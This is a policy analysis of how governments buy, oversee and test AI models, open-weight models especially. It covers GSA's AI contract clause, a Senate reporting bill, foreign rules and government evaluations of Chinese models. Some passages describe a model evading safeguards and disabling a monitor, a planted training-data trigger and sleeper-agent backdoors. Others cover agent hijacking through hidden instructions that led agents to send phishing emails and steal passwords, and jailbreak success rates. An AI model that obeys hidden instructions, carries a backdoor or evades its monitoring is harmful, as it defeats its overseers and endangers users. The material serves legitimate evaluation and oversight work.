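In October 2026, two senators proposed making suppliers report much more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, and it would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to disclose:

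- their security measures and who has access to a model's weights and training;
- any theft, sabotage or unauthorised access;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted on its own without a prompt or behaved in other worrying ways.

Companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights. They would have to report a material weakness in a model, or worrying behaviour by one, within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

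The Senate bill's reporting requirement goes further than GSA's clause, which requires contractors to report changes that make a model worse. The bill would also require them to report what a model had done, even if nobody had changed anything. A developer that saw its model disable a monitoring program during an internal test would presumably have to tell the Pentagon. But the bill does not require developers to run such tests, so the companies that look hardest for bad behaviour would have the most to report. The 90-day certification might offset this a little, because a false certification could expose the company to a suit under the False Claims Act.

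The bill would do less for open-weight models, because the senators behind it worried mainly about theft and insider threats, and nobody needs to steal public weights. Its rules on evaded safeguards would still be useful for a large supplier of open-weight models. However, the $100 million threshold would exclude most small companies that adapt such models for the military, as well as developers with no defence contract. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

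### California, Europe, Britain and Japan

Other governments have the same choice between making suppliers produce evidence and advising officials to ask for it. Most have chosen advice.

In March 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-5-26, which told state agencies to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would attest to, and explain, their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order binds the agencies that report to the governor, but suppliers have no duty under it until the state writes the certifications into its contracts. It calls for explanations of policies, not test results, so the documentation would be similar to what the federal software attestation form produced, but on different subjects. The explanations would give buyers more to check than a ticked box.

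In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI, which developed from terms the city of Amsterdam had written for its own purchases. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who gets public benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, but a supplier that signs a contract containing them must comply.

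The high-risk version comes closest to requiring test results. The supplier must test the system before delivery and hand over technical documentation, and the buyer has a right to audit. These requirements are easier for a supplier to accept because they follow the AI Act's, so it would have to do much of the same work anyway to sell the system in Europe. The Ferry Office's summariser would probably fall under the lighter version if it were in Europe.

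The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would be binding law if the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. When the Commission announced its plans for the act in April 2025, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and create a common policy on the cloud services that public bodies buy. It was concerned about capacity and Europe's dependence on foreign providers, and its aims did not include testing how AI models behave.

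The British government relies on guidance. Its *Guidelines for AI procurement*, from 2020, advise officials to assemble a team with varied skills, study the data before going to market and avoid "black box" systems that nobody can explain. The *AI Playbook*, from 2025, gives departments broader advice on using AI safely. A 2025 procurement policy note suggests questions departments can ask bidders about their use of AI, including whether they used it to write the bid. None of these documents requires suppliers to hand over test results. Central departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under a transparency standard, and they need information from their suppliers to fill in those records.

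Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline in May 2025 on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, screens planned uses for high risk, and uses checklists when buying a system and signing the contract. Ministries are expected to follow the guideline, but it is not a statute, and it applies to suppliers only through a ministry's specifications. A ministry can ask bidders for evidence about the quality and security of their systems' outputs. The Digital Agency did not set a common test or a minimum score, so the evidence a ministry gets depends on what its staff know to ask for.

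## Who answers for an open-weight model that has no vendor?

Under the June 2026 draft of GSA's AI clause, a developer that put a model online for free could have owed duties to an agency it had never dealt with. Companies objected, and GSA moved the duties to contractors and subcontractors that handle government data. When an agency buys an open-weight model as a service or inside a product, the seller now answers for how it runs the model, but nobody under contract answers for how the developer trained it. An agency that downloads the model itself has to answer for everything.

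### The dispute over GSA's June draft

According to Crowell & Moring's summary, GSA's June draft divided the work among four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. The draft required main contractors to pass a set of terms to each. Its definition of a developer included anyone who trained or published a model.

*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for small software companies, explains why passing on contract terms did not suit open-weight models. A contractor can pass on a term only to a company that agrees to it, usually in return for payment. Free models and software come with licences that provide the work "as is" and disclaim responsibility for the consequences. The contractor pays nothing and cannot change the wording. ACT thought the integrator role might even cover the makers of a free database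 program if a chatbot used it to store conversations. It warned that small developers would stop publishing if someone else's contract could bring them federal obligations, and that agencies would then depend more on a few large sellers of closed models.

Legally, a developer that signed nothing would probably have owed nothing. The contractor would have been in breach for failing to get the developer's signature, so its safe choice would have been to avoid open-weight models. Nvidia argued in its comment to GSA, which Will describes, that open publishers could not meet the flow-down terms, so the rule would shut them out of government work. It also argued that the rule would burden a publisher that might never receive any government data, even though the clause was meant to protect that data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews summed up the company's position: "Obligations should follow the data, not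 the model's authorship."

Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models for government users, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for "every aspect" of how a third party's AI system behaves after deployment. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can answer only for matters within their control and cannot, for example, guarantee that a model is politically neutral.

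Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, and Palantir would have carried the legal risk for models it did not make. Their requests, combined with others, would also have left a gap in responsibility. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers and exempt companies that build models into other software. ACT asked GSA to exempt open-source and open-weight developers that do not host a service. If GSA had agreed to both requests, no company would have answered for an open-weight model inside a contractor's product.

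The coalition's test of control is the most useful part of the debate, and it supports Palantir less than Palantir suggests. A platform does not control how a developer trained a model, so it cannot honestly guarantee that the model is neutral or free of hidden behaviour. But the platform chooses which model to offer, which version of the file to load, what standing instructions and filters to add, and whether to test the result, and it can reasonably answer for those choices. It can also report what it finds in tests, even when it cannot fix the cause.

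### The letter from more than 230 companies

Nvidia supported its comment with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), of 24 July. The letter compares open-weight models with the open-source software that now runs much of the internet. More than 230 companies signed it, including Meta and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) came out on 27 July.

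The signatories made two arguments that matter to a government buyer. Being closed does not make a model safe, since attackers can breach it and it can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. And a customer that can download a model does not depend on one provider, so it keeps what it has built if that provider raises prices or withdraws a product. Both arguments are sound reasons to allow open-weight models, but they do not settle who should produce evidence about a particular one.

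Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to head off any US ban or limit on open-weight models in the name of safety. GSA's clause was not its main subject. The campaign has continued in Congress. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

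### What GSA settled on

GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause, which defines a subcontractor as a firm that both supplies something for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. Developers that only publish weights fall outside this definition, which is close to what Nvidia wanted.

Palantir got less, because a company that sells the government access to a model is still the contractor and must carry out the clause, whoever trained the model. GSA did lower several standards. For example, the contractor need only use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. The contractor must also make reasonable efforts to provide factual answers, but this may require little of a company running someone else's weights, since it can choose a model and configure it well but did not design it.

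The final text adds three definitions that were not in the June draft, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A *fully open model* has public training code and data, while an *open-weight model* does not. An *open-LLM component* is a part of a language-model system that is free, open-source software, with source code that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute. The free programs that load a model's weights and generate text from them seem to qualify.

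These definitions matter for the terms on foreign control. Contractors do not have to pass those terms down for fully open models or open-LLM components, but open-weight models get no such exception. The likely reason is that an agency worried about a foreign government's influence can look for signs of it in public code and training data, so it needs to rely less on trusting the owner.

Inspection has limits even for a fully open model, because nobody can read trillions of words of training text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in models of several sizes by adding about 250 documents to the training data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a harmful behaviour might be harder to plant. Still, an inspector could easily miss 250 documents among many millions. Publishing the data makes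 it possible to trace such a problem after someone notices it, but does not ensure that anyone will.

The exception also has less effect than it seems to, because a developer that only publishes a model is not a subcontractor and would not have received the foreign-control terms anyway. The exception helps where a subcontractor runs the model. Suppose a contractor hires a small firm to host a model that will process the Ferry Office's accident reports. The contractor can leave the foreign-control terms out of the firm's subcontract if the model is fully open, but if it is merely open-weight, the contractor has to include them and the firm has to find out who controls the model's developer.

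It can be hard to tell which model a derivative was built from. The Business Software Alliance told GSA that developers routinely fine-tune open models or distil them (train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers), and that the finished model's documents often do not mention the original. The Alliance wanted GSA to allow open models of any origin as long as the contractor protected the data. GSA's exception is much narrower because it covers only fully open models, and few well-known models are fully open. The best-known candidates are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of popular models but not the full training data.

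GSA chose whoever holds the government's data as the party that answers for the model. Software buyers have faced the same problem for more than 20 years, because much of the software they use also has no vendor, and they have found someone to answer for it in four ways.

### The company that runs or packages the model

Thousands of people and companies develop the Linux operating system together, and nobody owns it as a product. In the early 2000s, nobody was therefore in a position to take it through Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating product security. This became a commercial problem in July 2002, when US policy began to require evaluated products for the security functions of national security systems.

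Linux had no single vendor either, and distributors took on that role. Companies such as SUSE in Germany and Red Hat in the United States choose a version of Linux, combine it with other programs, test the combination and sell support for it. In August 2003, SUSE and IBM, which wanted to sell servers running Linux, obtained the first Common Criteria certificate for a Linux product. The certificate was at a low assurance level, but Linux products reached higher levels within a few years. In 2007, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 was certified against a profile that required classification labels, a feature that had found almost no commercial market under the Orange Book. Red Hat could offer labels partly because the National Security Agency had released free code for them in 2000.

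The certificates covered specific versions of the distributors' own products on specific hardware. CentOS, a free system that volunteers built from Red Hat's published source code, was almost identical to Red Hat's product but had no certificate. An agency that wanted the assurance had to pay for a subscription, and subscription revenue funded the evaluations.

The equivalent for a model is a host or an integrator that selects a file, tests it, supports it and accepts responsibility for it. GSA's clause now assigns the duties to roughly this party. But Linux distributors employed programmers who could read the source code, find a fault and correct it, and a model host cannot read weights in this way. If it finds that a model invents the causes of accidents, it can add instructions or filters, train the model further at the risk of making it worse in other ways, or switch to another model.

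Hosts also earn money differently from Linux distributors, which had long-term subscribers. Several hosts may sell access to the same free model file and compete mainly on price. If one pays for a thorough evaluation and publishes the results, its rivals benefit too, so each host has a reason to wait for another to do it.

### A sponsor who pays for the testing

OpenSSL, the free encryption library, had the same problem, and outside money solved it for a time. Agencies may use only encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, but OpenSSL's volunteers could not easily afford the laboratory testing. A non-profit, the Open Source Software Institute, took the OpenSSL module through validation with backing from a Defense Department programme for medical logistics. NIST approved the module in 2006, withdrew approval later that year over questions about how it interacted with outside software, and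 approved a new version in early 2007.

Any agency or company, not only the sponsors, could use the certified module for free if it built the module from exactly the published source code and followed the published instructions. For a later version, users also had to get the code by a trustworthy route, so the project's foundation mailed it to them on CDs.

Sponsors paid for the certified OpenSSL module that a purchasing rule required, but not for the rest of the library, which millions of websites used. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw outside the certified module that let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. At the time, the project's foundation was receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations, and one person worked on the software full time.

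Sponsors also did not keep the certificate up to date with the software. The certified module worked only with an older series of OpenSSL, and free public support for the last version in that series ended in December 2019. NIST did not validate a replacement until August 2022. For more than two and a half years, users who needed the free certified module had to pay for support for the old library, use a commercial vendor's product or go without security fixes.

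Sponsorship could still suit open-weight models, because evaluating a file once costs less than having each host or agency repeat the work. GSA could be the sponsor, or several agencies could share the cost. The results would apply only to the exact file the laboratory tested, so compressed or fine-tuned copies would need at least a shorter second test. A sponsor would also have to decide what to test, since no standard for models is as precise as FIPS 140.

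### A steward with light duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, sets security rules for manufacturers of products with digital elements. For free software that no manufacturer sells, lawmakers created a category called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial use. The typical steward is a foundation that looks after a widely used program.

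A steward has to write and follow a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It cannot be fined for breaking these rules. Individual volunteers who contribute code have no duties under the act. Most of the act's requirements apply from December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well stewardship works.

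The heavier duties fall on manufacturers. A company that builds a free component into a product it sells must exercise due diligence over that component and report any flaws it finds to the maintainers. Member states must also ensure that public buyers take the act's security requirements into account. The steward helps manufacturers and buyers do their jobs but does not replace them.

The idea would be attractive for open-weight models because the duties are light. A steward could publish a model's official fingerprints, keep a list of known failures and give users an address for reporting new ones. The Ferry Office would find all of this useful, and a small developer could manage it.

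In its present form, however, the category fits models badly. The act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, but an open-weight model does not come with the source code for its training. Most of the leading open-weight models also come from single companies rather than foundation-supported projects. A steward also cannot recall a model. Users can install a fixed program and expect it to work much as before, but correcting a model usually requires new weights, which may behave differently in other ways, and thousands of copies and derivatives of the old weights will stay in use.

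An American agency could not impose such duties by contract, since the steward would not be a party to it. But the agency could prefer models that have a steward, which would give developers who want government users a reason to find one.

### The agency itself

An agency that downloads a model takes the place of the vendor. In September 2025, GSA made this easier for Llama models through an arrangement with Meta. GSA had already negotiated discounts with sellers of closed models, but Llama was free to download, so it had no price to negotiate. Instead, GSA reported that it had checked that the models met federal requirements, and agencies no longer had to work through the terms one by one.

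The arrangement reduced paperwork and gave agencies a model they could run on their own computers, keeping their data in-house, but it did not give them a supplier. Llama's licence provides the models "as is", and users make most of the promises in it, such as agreeing to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. If a new version of Llama were worse at summarising accident reports, Meta would not be in breach of anything.

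GSA's check helps small agencies without spare legal staff, but it covers only legal and security terms. Each agency still has to find out whether the model performs the agency's task well. Agencies may also share models with each other. If one agency fine-tunes Llama on its records and lends the result to another, the second agency relies on a derivative model made by a government office, which also has no contract to breach.

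Some agencies have the expertise to answer for a model themselves. A national laboratory with its own AI researchers may know more about a downloaded model than most commercial hosts do. The Ferry Office probably has nobody who could tell whether a fine-tuned model had lost its safeguards, and because the download is free, nothing in the transaction prompts anyone to check.

### Exemptions for open source

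Rule-makers have often exempted open source from requirements that assume a vendor. Each exemption is usually reasonable on its own, because a signature can't be required when there is nobody to sign. But together, the exemptions can leave an agency with less evidence about a free model than about one it buys, even if the two are equally risky.

Under the attestation rule that OMB withdrew in January 2026, a vendor that built free components into its product signed an attestation covering the whole product, but nobody signed one for the same components if an agency obtained them directly and for free.

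M-26-04, OMB's memorandum on language models, has a similar exemption for models under a free, open-source licence, but it is unclear whether some of the most popular models qualify. Llama's licence limits what users may do and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not consider the licence open source. A cautious agency would treat Llama as covered by the memorandum and collect at least its published use policy and model card, which don't require Meta's help to obtain.

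For now, the government's own reviews have the same gap. According to Will, White House officials said in August that they would examine closed models for security risks but not open ones, though they might change this as the technology advances.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market have had since August 2025 to prepare technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the models. Developers of open models are exempt from both duties if the licence is free and open source and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission said in guidelines from July 2025 that a licence with restrictions such as a limit on user numbers does not qualify, which probably excludes Llama.

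The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest that. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, look for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it gives the weights away. Protection against theft is of little use once the weights are public, but the evaluations would help everyone who downloads them.

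Under the American rules, the exemption depends on how an agency got the model, regardless of how powerful the model is. The European approach is better for safety because a developer's duties grow with the model's capabilities. Europe can do this because the AI Act applies to any developer on its market, whereas GSA and OMB are setting terms for purchases and have no authority over a developer that sells nothing to the government.

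### The Ferry Office's three routes under today's rules

Suppose that in December 2026 the Ferry Office wants to use an open-weight model from a developer that has no dealings with the government. The table shows each party's obligations on each of the three routes, assuming that the purchases go through GSA contracts and the model only writes summaries.

| | Hosted service | Part of a contractor's product | Download by staff |
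|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs GSA's clause | The host | The contractor, which passes terms to subcontractors that handle the Office's data | Nobody |
| Who supplies the use policy, user guidance, model card and way to report bad outputs | The host | The contractor | Nobody has to, so staff collect what the developer has published |
| Who reports changes that weaken the model | The host | The contractor | Nobody, but the file changes only if staff change it |
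| Who deletes the Office's data afterwards | The host | The contractor and its subcontractors | The Office |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The Office's authorizing official | The Office's authorizing official | The Office's authorizing official |
| What the developer owes the Office | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing beyond the licence |

When a company hosts the model for the Office, it must answer the Office's questions, but it can pass on little about training data beyond the developer's model card. If the host rents machines from a larger cloud company, that company may also handle the accident reports, which would make it a subcontractor.

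The product route brings in more companies, but its duties may not apply to the party that matters most. For example, an engineer with no connection to the contract might compress the model and post the smaller version online. The case-management contractor downloads it and hires a specialist firm to fine-tune it on the Office's old reports. The clause's terms apply to the specialist because it handles government data, but not to the engineer, although the compression may have damaged the model more than the fine-tuning did. The contractor has to answer for the finished product. To do this well, it would need to compare the compressed version with the original, but no rule specifically requires that comparison.

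If the contractor installs the product on the Office's own computers, some protections depend on settings that only the Office can change. In that case, GSA requires the contractor to supply the guidance, documentation and technical capability the Office needs. According to Zava, the contractor must delete the fine-tuned weights at the end of the contract unless the government directs otherwise in writing. If the Office wants another company to take over the system, it could ask for a copy before then.

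When an agency downloads a model, the main rules that still apply are OMB's rules for high-impact AI. They cover how an agency uses AI, however it obtained the model, so they would apply if the Office used a downloaded model to choose which ferries to inspect. They probably would not apply to the summaries, which would leave only the official's security decision.

Suppose two months later a university team publishes a paper showing that the model tends to leave engine faults out of its summaries. The host and the contractor probably have no duty to tell the Office. GSA requires notice of material changes to a model and material violations of the clause, but the model has not changed and nobody has violated the clause. The developer owes no notice either. On all three routes, the Office finds out only if someone on its staff reads the paper or someone else chooses to pass it on.

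The Office can then suspend the hosted service at once and ask the host for another model. If it wants to run the two models side by side before switching, the host must make reasonable efforts to allow this. The Office can also order the suspension of the built-in model, but it may lose the summariser inside its case files until the contractor has fitted a replacement. Staff can switch off the downloaded model in a minute and try another the same afternoon, if the Office has someone who knows how.

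The Office could close much of this gap through the contract by requiring the host or contractor to report any serious published flaw in the model within, say, ten days of learning about it. The supplier can control whether it meets this duty, so the duty passes the test that the contractors proposed. The contracting officer might have to justify departing from customary commercial terms to add it.

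For a model that its staff download, the Office could similarly pay a small support company to check the file's fingerprint, rerun the tests in the Office's reports after every change, keep the surrounding software up to date and watch for published flaws. Like a host, the company could not vouch for how the model was trained. But the Office would have a supplier that could lose its contract, as agencies had when they paid for a Linux subscription instead of using the free copy.

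## Can the government test open-weight models itself?

An agency that downloads a model has no supplier to ask for test results, but it can test the model itself without the developer's help or consent. The US government already does this on a small scale, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, which has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. CAISI concentrates on hacking, biology and security weaknesses. The Ferry Office could use the results to judge whether a model is easy to trick, but would learn little about how well the model summarises accident reports.

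### What a tester can do with the weights

An official tests a closed model by sending questions over the internet to the developer's computers. The developer can change the model, its standing instructions or its filters between tests. If the Ferry Office got a worse score in September than in June, it might not be able to tell whether the model had changed. With a downloaded file, staff can use the fingerprint to confirm that they have the same weights, then rerun the June questions. They can also set the program to always pick the most likely next word, which makes the answers almost exactly repeatable.

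Testers can keep their questions private by running a downloaded model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model receives the testers' questions and could train its next model on them. Testers of a downloaded model also see everything it writes while working out an answer, which sellers of closed models often hide or shorten.

Testers can also look inside an open-weight model by recording its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. In 2024, Anthropic researchers did this with models they had deliberately trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. A simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the activations when a model was about to misbehave. The researchers warned that misbehaviour nobody had planted might be harder to detect. An agency could run a similar classifier on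 a model it hosts, but customers of closed services rarely get access to activations.

The most useful freedom open weights give a buyer is to test the exact setup it will use. The Ferry Office, for example, could run its compressed copy of the model, with its own instructions and search tool, on its own badly scanned reports.

CAISI explains how it handles these choices in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It avoided the developer's online service because results there might differ, especially on security. It used a version that stores each weight in eight bits instead of 16 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests to check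 that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had distorted the results.

CAISI had less freedom with the closed American models in the comparison. To measure their full abilities, it used versions without the public products' outer safeguards, and it could get those versions only if the developers cooperated.

### What CAISI found from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

NIST announced the first results in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

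The security results matter more to an agency. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model carries them out. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. In jailbreaking, a user words a forbidden request to get past the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

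NIST published these figures with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers could reasonably wonder whether the government picked the tests to suit that message. Because the weights are public, any laboratory can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public benchmarks, but outsiders cannot repeat the private ones.

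CAISI often expresses a model's ability as the number of months it lags behind the leading models. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks, using a statistical method called item response theory. A gain of 400 points on its ability scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI then compares the model with older American models of the same ability. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

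GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was closer. CAISI judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. The table compares some of its CAISI scores, as percentages, with those of three stronger closed models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
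|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in public code | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
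| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer expert-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench, another coding benchmark. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so a developer may have trained on its problems, knowingly or not. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. PortBench may also be harder. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a coding benchmark of its own, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

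Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, so without CAISI's tests a buyer would have had no official figures on them. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks that CAISI's software repeatedly refined for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten attack-building tasks that contained no overtly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

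These safeguard tests favour the closed models in one respect. CAISI tested those models as the public gets them, with the developer's filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters. A company hosting GLM-5.2 for the Ferry Office could add its own filters, and the Office would then have to test the model and filters together.

### Two stronger models in the summer of 2026

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, on any of 41 flaws. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

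The institutes also put Kimi K3 in a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders or alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations.

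Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, because it was so good at exploiting security flaws. On 17 September, CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

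Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so several groups without a stake in Anthropic's sales could test it too, whereas the developer of a closed model can choose who tests it. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched what the best closed models could do six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). These groups used different tests,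 and all found a large gain in hacking ability.

### Who runs the tests for buyers?

CAISI needs expensive hardware to run large open-weight models. It ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. In early 2026, NIST published a notice asking which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. According to Hansen, a reporter for MeriTalk, NIST wanted companies that could set up a newly released model quickly, run it accurately, expand capacity fast and keep the service reliable, all without retaining data from the tests. NIST planned to ask for price quotations by the end of March and possibly award a contract by the end of June.

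NIST can avoid buying chips by using an outside host, but this carries some of the same risks as testing closed services. If the host loads the wrong file or uses a faulty setting, the model may look worse than it is. A host that keeps the test questions could also leak them. NIST's conditions on accuracy and data address both risks.

CAISI also signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA on 18 March 2026 about USAi, GSA's service for trying out models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help GSA and other agencies develop methods for evaluating performance, security and usefulness in real government work. GSA similarly says that CAISI supplies tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, GSA evaluates the models, and the two jointly write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

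Neither agency promised that CAISI would test each model a buyer was considering. The Ferry Office can therefore expect better instructions for testing, and perhaps a shared place to do it, but cannot send CAISI a model to evaluate. CAISI's public reports also cover the market unevenly. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and each of the open-weight evaluations above was mainly about a Chinese model. An agency that prefers an American open-weight model, as OMB encourages, may find less government test evidence about it.

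### The White House review leaves out open models

The White House set up a separate review for models that developers have not yet released. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and officials showed the plan to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the review covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, not open ones. Developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials also wrote that nothing in the framework should restrict open models after release.

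Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved. They have some reason to worry, since a cautious purchasing officer could easily mistake a completed review for a seal of quality, much as agencies misread FedRAMP authorizations.

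The exclusion may not be permanent. Officials told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Until the text is public, outsiders cannot confirm whether open models are still excluded.

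A voluntary review would probably not attract Chinese developers. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), one source says that companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the government and that "China doesn't care about that." Limits on the use of Chinese models are part of a separate negotiation over access and procurement. American developers of open-weight models would have more reason to take part. The case for reviewing their models before release is also stronger than for closed models, because published weights can't be recalled if a problem is found later.

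Governments can test an open-weight model before its weights are released, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. They published their findings four days before the date Moonshot had set for the release. But they had to test the hosted model, whose setup limited them to a selection of hacking tests. They also could not have compared the tested model's fingerprint with that of the weights file, which Moonshot had not yet published.

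### What a good result cannot rule out

A score applies to one model file in one setup, and small changes to the setup can change it. On the mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out Z.ai's recommended short instruction for formatting answers. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and limits on length. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% in its own report and 24% two weeks later with UK AISI, without explaining the difference. An agency that compares two models should therefore run both itself under the same settings, or take both scores from the same report.

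Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards after release, so CAISI treats its refusal tests as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

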